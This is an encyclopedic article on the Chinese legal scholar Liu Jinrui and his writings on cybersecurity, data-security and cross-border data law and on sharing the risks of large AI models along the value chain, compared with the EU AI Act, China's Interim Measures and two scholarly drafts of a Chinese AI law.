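# Liu Jinrui (刘金瑞), Chinese scholar of cyber, data and AI law

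## Career and early work on cyber and data law

Liu Jinrui (刘金瑞) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes on cybersecurity, data and, more recently, generative AI. In 2025 Liu worked in Beijing at the Institute of Rule of Law of the China Law Society (中国法学会法治研究所), according to the affiliation given in an article published that year in the social-science journal of Xi'an Jiaotong University. The article, *生成式大模型沿人工智能价值链的风险共治* ("Risk Co-Governance of Large Generative Models along the AI Value Chain"), discusses how the parties that build, supply and use large AI models should share the management of the models' risks.

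The China Law Society, China's official national association of legal scholars and practitioners, supported the 2025 article with a "ministerial-level" (部级) grant. The term refers to the grant's rank in the Chinese funding hierarchy, below the national funds. A grant of this rank does not make the article government policy.

The author notes in Liu's two best-documented earlier articles give Liu's affiliation as the China Law Society. Readers can easily mistake Liu's employer for the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a separate body whose researchers led an unofficial draft of a Chinese AI law, especially since the institute publishes *Global Law Review* (环球法律评论), where both articles appeared. No known document places Liu at CASS.

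Most of what is known about Liu's career also comes from those notes. In 2016 Liu was an assistant research fellow (助理研究员) in the Society's Legal Information Department. By early 2021 Liu had moved to the Institute of Rule of Law and become an associate research fellow (副研究员), a rank roughly equal to associate professor. The 2025 article lists the institute but no rank. Liu also took part in a major National Social Science Fund project, begun in 2018, on legal safeguards for the internet economy.

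Liu's degrees, universities and date of birth remain unknown, as does any advisory post or office in a learned society. Liu could easily be confused with others of the same name, so a biographical detail about a "Liu Jinrui" may describe someone else unless something ties it to the China Law Society or to these writings.

The earliest works that Liu cites date from 2011 to 2014. One covers the control of audiovisual content as telephone, television and internet networks merged. Two others cover American cybersecurity policy and the bills then before Congress. Liu continued to start from American law, and this approach shaped the first of the longer articles.

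### Critical infrastructure and the Cybersecurity Law

China's Cybersecurity Law sets security duties for network operators, with a separate section for critical systems. The legislature published a first draft in July 2015 and a second in July 2016, as the lawyers Tang and Sun (2016) recount in *《中华人民共和国网络安全法（草案）》二次审议稿解读*. It passed the law that November. Between the second draft and the law's passage, Liu published *我国网络关键基础设施立法的基本思路和制度建构* (2016), on the basic approach and institutional design for legislation on critical infrastructure. The paper goes through the second draft article by article.

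Power grids, banks, transport and water supply had come to depend on networks that outsiders could attack. Liu pointed to Stuxnet, the virus that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American intrusions into Chinese networks. But protection costs money and regulation burdens business, so a law has to limit where the heavy duties apply. Liu argued that "critical" should mean bearing on national or public security, and that lesser problems belonged in other statutes.

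Liu wanted compulsory security standards for private operators of designated facilities, possibly with exemptions for small firms and ordinary commercial IT products. The national cyberspace authority would designate the facilities, notify their operators in confidence and keep the list secret so that attackers could not use it to choose targets. In return, the state would treat companies as partners, sharing threat information with them and shielding those that met the standards from some liability. For instance, if hackers stole customers' data from a compliant operator, the operator might not owe those customers punitive damages.

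The foreign evidence for this bargain is stronger on information sharing than on compulsory standards. Liu presented compulsory standards for private infrastructure as the lesson of American and European legislation, but the American model was the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, a bill that never passed. The Obama administration fell back on a voluntary framework. Information sharing became American law in 2015, and Liu fairly reported the objections that companies distrusted the promised immunity and that an immunity that sacrifices the rights of third parties is hard to justify. The second objection also applies to Liu's proposal on punitive damages, which would take a remedy away from customers who had no part in the bargain.

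Liu also argued in the article that network security covers content as well as systems. Liu proposed a chapter on "network content security" that could include real-name registration, content grading and rules for removing information, partly as a defence against foreign interference in the name of internet freedom. Liu also proposed a clause that would have allowed China to respond to cyberattacks with technical counterstrikes and economic sanctions.

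The legislature did not adopt Liu's proposed structural changes. DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2018), a translation from a Stanford University project, shows that the law kept a chapter on "support and promotion" that Liu had wanted to delete, and the chapter titles that Liu had wanted to replace with "system security" and "content security". The law also uses the term "critical *information* infrastructure", which Liu had opposed. Other scholars had defended the term because it limits the law to the networked part of a facility. Liu replied that ordinary readers would take it to mean only telecoms and IT, and that nobody would call a nuclear power station information infrastructure.

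The later rules came closer to Liu's position on secrecy. Duan, Cai and Wang (2021) explain in *《关键信息基础设施安全保护条例》速读* that under the State Council's 2021 regulations, sector regulators identify the facilities and notify the operators, but do not have to publish the results. Liu had wanted the cyberspace authority to identify the facilities instead. Chen Yuefeng (2018) cites Liu's article in *关键信息基础设施保护的合作治理*, a study of cooperative governance in protecting critical information infrastructure.

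One of Liu's smaller objections, which mattered for the later work, concerned data storage. The second draft required critical operators to store data in China but let them send it abroad after a security assessment. Liu thought the drafters had not decided what the rule was for. If the aim was to keep data within reach of Chinese investigators, Liu argued, the rule should apply to every operator. If it was to protect national security, critical operators should not export the data at all, and the assessment itself might reveal which facilities were on the secret list. The final law kept both the storage rule and the exception.

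### Data security as the control of risk

The first draft of a second statute, the Data Security Law, came out in July 2020. Liu responded in *数据安全范式革新及其立法展开* (2021), on a new paradigm of data security and how to legislate for it. The law, in force since September 2021, requires the state to classify data by importance and sets duties for those who handle it.

Liu starts from the view that older security law is designed to keep intruders out. Information security, the concern of the 1980s and 1990s, protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Network security also requires systems to run reliably and recover from attack. Neither addresses the harm that can come from combining individually harmless data. Liu's example is the fitness app Strava, which in 2018 published a heat map of 27 million users' exercise routes. Because American soldiers used the app, the map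 revealed the location of military bases in Afghanistan, even though no one had broken into a system.

Liu therefore divides data security into the security of the data themselves, which keeps the three traditional requirements, and the security of data use, which has two others. Legitimacy rules out abuses such as manipulating what people see and believe. Controllability (可控性) is the ability to keep risk at an acceptable level while data flow and are combined and analysed on a large scale. The definition does not specify what level is acceptable, and in practice Liu leaves much of that question to the regulators who decide which data need special care.

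Such data are "important data" (重要数据), a class between state secrets and public information. Liu defines them as data from fields such as finance, transport, energy, health and e-government that could gravely harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if they leaked or someone combined and analysed them. Liu reasoned that dangerous analysis depends on sensitive data, so a state that controls the movement of those data has less need to police every analysis. Beyond these controls, Liu favoured a short list of prohibited uses, such as political advertising based on data analysis.

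Personal information is a hard case because one person's record rarely threatens a country, but millions of records might. A 2017 Chinese draft rule would have required a security assessment once the data covered 500,000 people or reached 1,000 gigabytes. Liu thought volume alone was a poor measure and preferred the definition used in American foreign investment reviews, which also takes into account the kind of data and whose data they are. But Liu rejected the review system itself, believing it had become an opaque tool of trade policy, as when President Trump ordered a Beijing company in 2020 to sell the hotel-software firm StayNTouch.

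Set beside the statute in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), the proposals had mixed fortunes:

| Question | Liu's proposal | Data Security Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies important data? | Sector regulators, mostly after holders declare their own data, with a right to contest the decision | Regions and departments draw up catalogues, under national coordination |
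| Do handlers assess their risks? | Yes, at regular intervals | Yes, with reports to the regulator |
| Where does security review belong? | Inside the existing cybersecurity review | In a "data security review system" whose decisions are final |
| Do export controls apply to data? | No, they cannot work | Yes, for data in controlled categories |
| Can important data leave China? | Only with special authorisation | Critical operators follow the Cybersecurity Law; the cyberspace authority and other departments write the rules for everyone else |

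Liu argued that export controls depend on licences and customs posts, which data sent over the internet never passes through, and that they assess each item separately and so miss the risk created by combining data. This is a good argument against using export controls as the general system for data, but a weaker one against a clause limited to controlled categories, such as technical files for goods that already need a licence. Later practice on security review moved closer to Liu's position. Since February 2022, China's revised Cybersecurity Review Measures have also covered data handling by online platforms. This does not show that legislators followed the article, because their first draft was public before the article appeared and other people were also making proposals.

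In the same issue of *Global Law Review*, Xu Ke (2021), in *自由与安全* ("Freedom and security"), read the draft law as making the free flow of data across borders the basic principle and security the limit on it. Xu agreed that important data must stay controllable, but the two scholars differ on the default. Liu starts from risk and would bar important data from leaving the country unless a regulator makes an exception, while Xu starts from free movement and asks what justifies a restriction. The choice matters most for data that no one has yet classified. Liu's narrow definition of important data reduces the difference, but only if regulators keep to it. *中国数据安全立法形势、困境与对策*, another commentary on the draft, warned legislators against a similar broadening of the concept of a data-security interest.

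### Personal information and data across borders

The third statute of the period, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, gives people rights over information about them, including the rights to consult, copy, correct, delete and transfer it (Wang Qinghua, *个人信息权的体系化解释*, 2022). While the law was still in preparation, Liu argued that it, and not the Data Security Law, should govern the export of personal information. He reasoned that rules on exporting personal information protect individual dignity, while controls on important data protect the state, so both should apply only to collections large and sensitive enough to threaten national security. The law places duties on companies that send large amounts of data abroad, as JURIST's *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2024) describes.

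*Towards a Global Regulatory Framework for Cross-Border Data Flows* (Liu 2022), an English-language article in *Frontiers of Law in China*, applied the distinction to international law. Trade negotiators treat data flows as a commercial matter, but the flows also affect privacy, national security and the power of courts and police to obtain evidence. Liu argued that trade talks could not accommodate all of these concerns and proposed a separate instrument for each. A clear definition of important data would serve as a "negative list" for national security. Companies would be accountable for what happens to personal information abroad, which would reduce the need for official checks before it leaves. States would agree on rights of access to data for courts and police instead of requiring companies to store it domestically.

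This last proposal settles half of the question that Liu had raised in 2016. If local storage is meant to help investigators, a right of access can do that without keeping the data in the country. The proposal remains strict on security, and much depends on the negative list. If regulators draw it broadly or are slow to publish it, companies will have to treat data whose status is unclear as restricted, and the lighter regime will help them little.

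In *论中国数据跨境制度的现状、问题与纾困路径*, Ye Chuanxing and Yan Wenguang of Renmin University are more critical of the Chinese system that Liu takes as a starting point. They find that it over-protects security in practice, fits poorly with international rules and leaves companies with high compliance costs for uncertain results. They also think it lacks a theoretical basis and propose basing it on an account of data sovereignty that balances the interests at stake. Their remedies include special rules for particular industries and localities, whereas Liu relies on one general division by type of risk. According to JURIST, China has shown signs of relaxing its controls since the second half of 2023, which is consistent with both Liu's call for fewer prior checks and Ye and Yan's complaint about costs.

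## Governing large models along the AI value chain

Liu's work on data security dealt with harmless pieces of data that become dangerous when combined. Liu's 2025 article on large models deals with a similar difficulty. A large model is a general-purpose AI model, such as one that generates text, on which many different products can be built. A model may look acceptable when its developer finishes training it but do harm later, when another firm uses it in a way the developer never considered. Liu examines who should look for such dangers and who should respond to them.

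The article traces risk along the "AI value chain", which runs from those who train a model (upstream) to those who build on it, use it or are affected by it (downstream). Some risks begin in training and pass down the chain. If the training text is full of errors about a disease, for instance, every health product built on the model can inherit them. Deployment adds other risks, which depend on how the model is used. A chatbot that occasionally invents a fact is a more serious problem for a court clerk than for someone planning a holiday.

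Liu distinguishes five parties: the provider and the deployer of a model, and the provider, the users and the affected persons of an AI system built on it. One company can play several roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and runs ChatGPT on it. The parties depend on one another and have unequal control. A model's provider can retrain it but may know little about the systems that others build on it. A system's provider knows its purpose and can add filters, but usually cannot examine the model's training data. Users see the failures, and affected persons may suffer from a decision without knowing that AI was involved.

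Liu concludes that the parties must share the work of assessing and responding to risks, each according to its role and abilities, an approach called "risk co-governance" (风险共治). The division of knowledge among the parties is not enough to support this conclusion. The law can hold a car maker responsible for the whole car, even though it does not make its own brakes, and leave it to get what it needs from its suppliers. Liu's case is strongest where no party can take on that kind of responsibility. A model provider cannot vouch for thousands of products, many of them unknown to it, and a small firm that builds one of those products has little power to demand answers from a large laboratory.

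Earlier research distinguished the parties in the value chain and proposed that upstream developers share more information. Liu thinks both this research and the law neglect how the parties will work together once they have that information. In Liu's view, the EU and China lead the world in legislating on large models, but each concentrates on one link in the chain.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Article 53 requires providers of all such models to document them, give information to firms that want to build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that any model trained with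 more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this class. Separate rules classify AI systems by use, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and emergency medical triage.

Liu objects that only providers in the upper tier have to assess and mitigate risks across the entire chain. The act's wording supports this. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development, release or use, and the act defines systemic risk partly by its capacity to spread at scale across the value chain. No other party has so wide a duty. But even this duty is limited to large-scale risks from the most capable models, so it would not normally cover a tool that wrongly assesses some of the patients at one hospital.

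For harms of that size, the act divides responsibility among several parties. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life. The organisation that deploys the system must monitor it and report serious incidents, and public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Under Article 25, a firm that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes on the maker's duties, and a supplier whose component goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give. Liu's broader complaint that existing law regulates only one link in the chain is therefore too strong for the EU.

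Liu could reply that dividing the work is different from doing it together, and Article 9 of the act partly supports this reply. It limits the system maker's risk management to risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. A defect that can be fixed only by retraining the underlying model may therefore fall outside the system maker's duties and also be too small to count as systemic, leaving nobody with a clear duty to fix it. The documents required by Article 53 do not close this gap, because they pass information downstream. No provision requires the provider of an ordinary model to study a customer's intended use or to act on what the customer later discovers. A contract under Article 25 could require both, if the customer has enough bargaining power.

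Open release widens the gap. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk, because the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use are already public. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.) Article 25, however, exempts suppliers of open-source components from the written agreement but expressly keeps general-purpose models within the rule. It is hard to see how this would work for a model that anyone can download, since the developer may never learn who the other party is.

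The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break them since August 2026. The high-risk rules, which best answer Liu's criticism, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in the act, such as triage, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

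### China's Interim Measures

Liu also criticizes China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Liu argues that they mainly regulate companies that offer services downstream but don't regulate "pure" providers of large models, which limits how well they can control the models' risks.

Liu's criticism fails for laboratories that serve the public through a programming interface, which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide a service, including through such an interface, so a laboratory that sells access this way can be a provider even if it has no app of its own. Providers' duties also extend back to training, since Article 7 requires them to use data and foundation models from lawful sources.

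It succeeds for a developer that only licenses a model to other firms or publishes its weights. Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. Regulators appear to have chosen this limit deliberately, since their April 2023 draft mentioned the development of generative AI products as well as their use, and the final text dropped that mention and added the exemption. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* finds a tension in the Measures between controlling risk and encouraging innovation, and the exemption favours innovation. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) observes that open-source models play a significant part in the Chinese economy, although the Measures do not seem to address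 them specifically.

Even where the Measures apply to a laboratory, they fit it awkwardly. Article 9 gives a service provider the legal responsibilities of a content producer. But a laboratory that sells access to its model through an interface may not know what a customer's app publishes, and the customer, who does know, cannot change how the model was trained. The Guangzhou Internet Court faced this problem in February 2024, in a copyright case about pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The defendant's website generated the pictures with another company's model. The court treated the defendant as a service provider, held it liable and ordered it to prevent its website from generating more infringing pictures. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman images from the training data, because the defendant had not trained the model.

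Regulators have filled part of the gap. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), services with "public opinion attributes", which can influence or mobilise the public, need a security assessment. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee told firms that build such services on someone else's model to use a model the authorities had already put on file. This gives model developers a commercial reason to seek approval even when no rule requires it. The incentive is weaker for tools that are not open to the public, because the firms that make them may not need approval either.

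Several scholars share Liu's diagnosis. Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance*, found that the Measures try to govern the whole life cycle of generative AI but do not clearly distinguish upstream model providers from downstream deployers, which leaves it uncertain who is accountable. Qin Ruibiao (2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, argues that the problem comes from older rules built around platform responsibility, which suited companies that ran their own algorithms but have not adapted to an industry in which one firm supplies the model and others supply the applications. Liu Xuerong (2024) of Jilin University, in *从失范到规范*, proposes regulating foundation models, specialised models and services as separate layers and tracing responsibility back through them.

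Layered regulation is the main alternative to Liu Jinrui's scheme. It defines each party's duties more clearly, and a regulator can enforce it against one company at a time. Its weakness is risks that arise between the layers, such as when a sound model and a well-designed product fail in combination. Liu's scheme addresses those risks but leaves it less certain who is responsible for them. The two could be combined by giving each layer its own duties and having the parties work together only on dangerous uses.

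The Measures remained the main Chinese rules on generative AI in late 2026. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that calls for risk monitoring and supervision but sets no detailed duties for the value chain. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but did not publish an official draft.

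### Four proposals

Liu first proposes that model providers should have a duty to inform downstream parties, with any necessary rules for models released under an open-source licence. Because Liu treats open release as part of this duty, the proposal is better read as a set of conditions on publishing a model than as a case for a ban. Complying would take providers fairly little effort, since one good account of a model's training, test results and known failures can serve everyone who downloads it.

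It is less clear how much a developer can be expected to foresee. Partnership on AI, an AI policy non-profit, considers providers' responsibilities after the development phase particularly complicated for open models. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* points to the legal risk for developers who cannot predict what others will do with their work. Developers could still be required to disclose what they know, but a duty to anticipate every use would be open to this objection and might persuade small developers to stop publishing.

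The second proposal, a multi-party risk assessment when someone deploys a large model for a high-risk purpose, is the most distinctive of the four and the hardest to carry out. It is attractive because testing a model alone leaves out much of what determines whether people come to harm. Li Zewei, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing reach a similar position in *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究*, which proposes assessing generative AI by how faithful a system's output is, how far the system has spread and how readily users accept what it tells them, and how well the authorities can manage it. An exploratory application to clinical decision support drew attention to the informal spread of such tools through medical work. A laboratory could measure the faithfulness of the output, but it would need a hospital's help to measure spread and user acceptance. The exercise shows how an assessment might be organised, though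 it did not test whether a joint assessment prevents more harm than a separate one.

A popular model may have hundreds of high-risk uses, and its provider cannot meet with every hospital and bank. Standard questions and shared test results would help, but standardizing the process also brings it closer to the documentation that EU law already requires. Accountability is also a problem, because if a model provider, a software firm and a hospital all approve an assessment that turns out to be wrong, each can blame the others. Liu's principle that duties should follow role and ability limits this danger only if the law also names one party to lead the assessment and answer for it. The firm that builds the high-risk product is the natural choice, since it knows the product's purpose and deals with both the model provider and the customer.

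Liu's third proposal is a transparency system for AI systems built on large models. China's rules on "deep synthesis" have required labels on AI-generated content since 2023, but a customer who is refused a loan cannot learn from such labels whether the bank used a model in the decision, or which one. It matters which model was used because failures in apparently unrelated products may have a common source. Companies may resist naming their suppliers, and a regulator could address that concern by keeping the names in a confidential register.

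The fourth proposal, joint monitoring and response, would send information back up the value chain. Users and affected people usually notice a failure first, but the model's provider may be the only one able to correct its cause. Companies need a reason to take part, as with the information sharing that Liu proposed in 2016, because a firm that reports a failure may be supplying evidence against itself. The law could protect the report but leave the injured person's claim intact, which the 2016 proposal did not fully do.

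### An illustration: a medical triage tool

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes the weights of a large model under a free licence. The model falls below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the developer runs no public service. A software firm downloads the model and builds a tool that questions patients on a screen in a hospital's emergency department and ranks them by urgency. The training text described heart attacks mostly through symptoms typical of men. A woman having a heart attack arrives with nausea and back pain, the tool gives her a low priority, and she waits three hours.

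The table sets out the main duties, assuming the EU's high-risk rules apply. Medical-device and health law would add other duties in both places. The last column applies Liu's four proposals to the case. Its division of tasks is inferred from the roles Liu gives the parties.

| Party | EU AI Act | China's Interim Measures | Liu's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Copyright policy and public summary of training content | No specific duty | Publish the model's known limits, help with the assessment, respond to reported defects |
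| Software firm | Risk management, testing, design for human oversight, monitoring after sale, incident reports | If it serves the public: lawful data and model, accurate output, complaints channel | Organise the joint assessment, disclose the underlying model, pass reports upstream |
| Hospital | Trained oversight, monitoring, incident reports; a rights assessment if it provides a public service | Possibly the same duties as the firm, if it offers the tool to patients | Contribute knowledge of its patients and working practices, report errors |
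| Patient | Notice that the tool is in use, and an explanation of the decision | Right to complain to the service provider | Notice, and a way to report harm |

In the EU the software firm would carry most of the burden. It should have tested the tool on women with heart attacks before selling it, and if it had, the act would have worked without any joint assessment. If the firm missed the problem, the hospital would report the incident to it and to the authorities, and the firm could add a rule that sends anyone with those symptoms to a nurse. The model's developer might never hear of it, and other firms with triage tools built on the same model would keep the same defect until it showed up in their own patients, unless the authorities recognised the pattern.

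In China the outcome depends first on who uses the tool. Because patients answer its questions themselves, it arguably serves the public, and the firm or the hospital may count as a provider. If only nurses used it, the Measures might not apply. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong of the China University of Political Science and Law explain that current AI rules concentrate on service providers and do not directly regulate users. They say an injured person must therefore turn to general law, including liability for fault under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, but that fault liability is poorly suited to such complex and opaque systems. The patient here might show that the hospital should have had a nurse check the ranking, but it would be harder to show that the hospital should have known about a flaw in the training text.

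Liu's scheme would add two chances to avoid the harm. The developer's description of the training text might have alerted the firm, and a joint assessment would have put people who knew the model in contact with doctors who knew how often women's heart attacks go unrecognised. After the incident, a report to the developer could lead to a public warning and a corrected model, which would also help patients in other hospitals. But the developer could not recall copies already downloaded, and each firm would have to install the correction itself.

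## Liu's proposals and the drafting of a Chinese AI law

Liu's four proposals would give new duties to model developers and to the firms that build on their models. Few companies will accept such duties until a law imposes them, and China has no general AI law. Two groups of scholars have written unofficial drafts, the Model AI Law and the Scholars' Draft. Liu probably contributed to a late version of the Model AI Law.

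### Evidence of a drafting role

A research group at CASS published version 1.0 of the Model AI Law in August 2023 without naming individual authors. The evidence about Liu comes from version 3.0. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues), the archive record of a multilingual edition dated June 2025, lists 30 creators, including "LIU, Jinrui".

This is probably Liu Jinrui of the China Law Society. The subject matches Liu's field, and the Society's association for network and information law hosted the March 2025 forum at which version 3.0 of the draft came out, according to *Legal Daily* in *智能向善的新解法* (2025). But the record gives names only in the Latin alphabet, without affiliations, and different Chinese names can share the spelling "Liu Jinrui".

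The record also doesn't show what each person did. Zhou Hui, a CASS researcher on AI law, is listed first, and the other names follow in roughly alphabetical order, so Liu's place in the list doesn't show how much Liu contributed. Some of the 30 may only have translated the text or commented on it.

It is unknown whether Liu worked on version 2.0 or on version 1.1, which the CASS group issued in September 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). In *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) name all seven members of the group that drafted the Scholars' Draft of March 2024, and Liu is not one of them. He is not known to have given a conference speech or press statement about an AI law.

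### Duties along the chain

Both drafts cover the development of AI as well as its provision and use. A laboratory that only licenses its model to other firms, and so falls outside the Interim Measures, would have duties under either draft. Enacting either one would therefore largely resolve Liu's most direct complaint about Chinese law. Version 1.0 and the Scholars' Draft came out before Liu's 2025 article, so the article cannot have influenced them.

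The closest match is with Liu's proposal for joint monitoring and response. Under Article 34 of the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), available in English from DigiChina, a provider that has a security incident must notify the developer, who must investigate immediately. If the problem arose during development, the developer must warn other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is fixed. The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", so a dangerous error by the hypothetical triage tool would probably count as an incident. The software firm would then notify the model's developer, and the developer would warn other firms with similar tools, whereas EU law doesn't guarantee either step.

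The hospital is likely to notice the error first, and this is where the draft is weak. It treats the hospital as a user, and its chapter on obligations binds only developers and providers. Article 33 encourages others to report vulnerabilities but does not require them to. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong note that Version 3.0 defines users in the same way. They argue that professional users whose work could create serious risks should also have duties, including risk management, control of the data they enter, and system maintenance. Such duties would make the hospital part of the shared work that Liu Jinrui describes.

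Under Zhang and colleagues' draft, the information goes through the state instead. Developers and providers report major incidents to the regulator (Article 43), which collects and analyses safety information and issues warnings (Article 63). A regulator with reports from many hospitals might notice a pattern that no single firm could see. But it would need to know that the failing products share a model. Neither draft expressly requires providers to disclose which model a product uses, though Liu's transparency proposal could supply that information.

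Under both drafts, developers and providers each do their own risk assessments. Version 1.0 is closer to Liu's proposal because Article 38 requires developers to support the provider's risk management and share their risk records, subject to trade secrets. This has an advantage over a fully joint assessment because the provider leads and remains answerable. But the hospital has no role, and the developer does not have to study how doctors will use the product. Under Article 67 of the Scholars' Draft, regulators, companies and research bodies are to collaborate on assessing and handling risks, but none of them has a specific task. Both drafts also use Liu's word 共治 ("co-governance"), but for general cooperation between government, business and the public.

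Liu's proposed duty to inform downstream firms has only partial equivalents. Article 43 of version 1.0 requires the developer of a foundation model (large model) to set rules for its use and help other firms meet their obligations. Article 90 of the Scholars' Draft requires a contract that covers permitted uses, risk handling and liability. A large laboratory could satisfy Article 90 with standard terms that put every risk on the customer and disclose nothing about the training data.

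The Scholars' Draft does more than Version 1.0 for people affected by a system who do not operate it. Version 1.0 gives users the right to an explanation, while Article 35 of the Scholars' Draft gives it to anyone whose rights the system may significantly affect. That person may also reject a decision made by AI alone and ask for a human to take part in a new one. Under Article 72, doctors may treat AI decisions only as a reference. A nurse's check at the right moment would have helped the woman with the heart attack more than any later exchange between companies.

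### The most critical systems

Each draft has a stricter regime for AI that it considers especially important or dangerous. The table compares the main rules.

| Question | Model AI Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Products and services on a "negative list" kept by the national AI authority | AI in critical infrastructure; AI with a major effect on life, freedom or dignity; foundation models above a certain scale |
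| What official control? | A permit before development or provision; the person in charge must be a Chinese citizen | Registration within seven working days of official notice |
| How often must firms check? | Audit at least every two years, as for all providers | Risk assessment at least once a year, with a report to the regulator |
| Who pays for harm? | A developer or provider that breached its duties, unless it proves it was not at fault, as for all AI | The provider, unless it proves it was not at fault |
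| What is the highest fine? | 50 million yuan or 4% of annual revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover |

The drafts differ in how they judge danger. Version 1.0 uses the importance of the AI and the harm that would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or misused it. This repeats the weakness Liu found in older data security law, which concentrated on keeping intruders out. The triage tool fails without being attacked, and the harm test does not cover ordinary error, though the authority could still list the tool because of its importance. The Scholars' Draft uses the harm the AI may cause, whatever the reason, so the tool would count as critical because lives depend on it.

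Zhang and colleagues treat a foundation model, such as the one inside the tool, as critical only if its computing power, number of parameters and use exceed a certain level, which they leave open. A modest model used in a few hospitals might fall below that level, as it does under the EU AI Act. Article 77 could fill some of the gap, since it requires developers of "general AI" to assess safety regularly and report the results. The Chinese term can mean either human-like AI or general-purpose AI, and the draft defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities and uses in many fields, which could include ordinary large models. Even so, the developer would be testing its own model apart from any particular use.

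Version 1.0 avoids the threshold problem by giving duties to every developer of a foundation model, whatever its size. Each must manage risks, set up an oversight body made up mainly of outsiders, and publish an annual social responsibility report. The permit system also accounts for downstream changes, because a firm must apply again if a new use or group of users changes the risk. But under this system a regulator examines one applicant's papers, whereas Liu wants the parties to examine the risk together. Permits are also expensive for business. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) explains that version 2.0 clearly separated permits from simple registration to avoid excessive compliance burdens.

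### Open-source models

Liu would require model providers to inform downstream parties and would adapt the rules for open-source releases. His position falls between those of the two drafts.

Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft excludes free and open-source AI from the law. In the triage case, the developer would have no obligation to the software firm, not even to describe the training text, but the firm would still be responsible for the product it sells. Article 90 exempts providers of open-source foundation models from shared liability for what others do with them. That exemption would be unnecessary if Article 95 already covered every such model. The drafters may have meant Article 90 for open-source models that are not free of charge, but the text is unclear on this.

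Version 1.0 encourages open-source platforms and communities but contains no exemption for them. It defines a provider as anyone who offers AI to the public, for profit or not, so a university laboratory that publishes a model would have to register it and audit it every two years. The laboratory also could not fulfil the duties to suspend a faulty model or to stop supplying a firm that breaks the law, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

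Later versions became more favourable to open source. Global Times reported that version 2.0 added details on open-source AI and intellectual property. Zhou and colleagues report that version 3.0 includes incentives for open source and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. According to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025), the updated proposal would also clarify when developers of open-source models may train on protected works. These changes do more to protect developers than to inform downstream firms.

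The government has reasons to keep the burden light. In Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), researchers led by a team at Tongji University credit the existing exemptions for open-source release and research with encouraging innovation while keeping risks under control. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* gives the strategic reason that government, financial and military users can run open models offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Neither reason is an argument against a short statement of a model's known defects. Government and military users would need one as much as a hospital does, because faults in an offline copy remain uncorrected until someone tells its owner about them.

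### One comprehensive law or separate rules

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work toward an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. It planned to submit a draft to the legislature in 2024, but the public did not see one that year. In the 2024 symposium *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, in which Zhou Hui and members of the Scholars' Draft group took part, the editors wrote that most academics who wrote on the subject by then wanted faster legislation, but that the aims, structure and detailed rules remained in dispute.

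Wang Yi of the CASS Institute of Law argues for a single statute in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). China's AI rules are scattered across many laws, and Wang argues that without a common purpose they leave some risks unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang proposes trust as that purpose. A statute could also provide a legal basis for ministry rules. China's Legislation Law bars ministries from imposing new duties on companies without a basis in a statute or a State Council decision or regulation, so a ministry would need such a basis to bind pure model developers.

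A senior official in the legislature has supported waiting, telling a Beijing forum that AI needs regulation but that a comprehensive law is not immediately urgent, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach*. Ministries can also revise a set of measures more easily than the legislature can amend a statute, and a definition written for chatbots may not suit the next kind of system well. But separate rules tend to follow the boundaries between ministries. The triage tool falls under several ministries, so each regulator could reasonably assume that another was monitoring the model.

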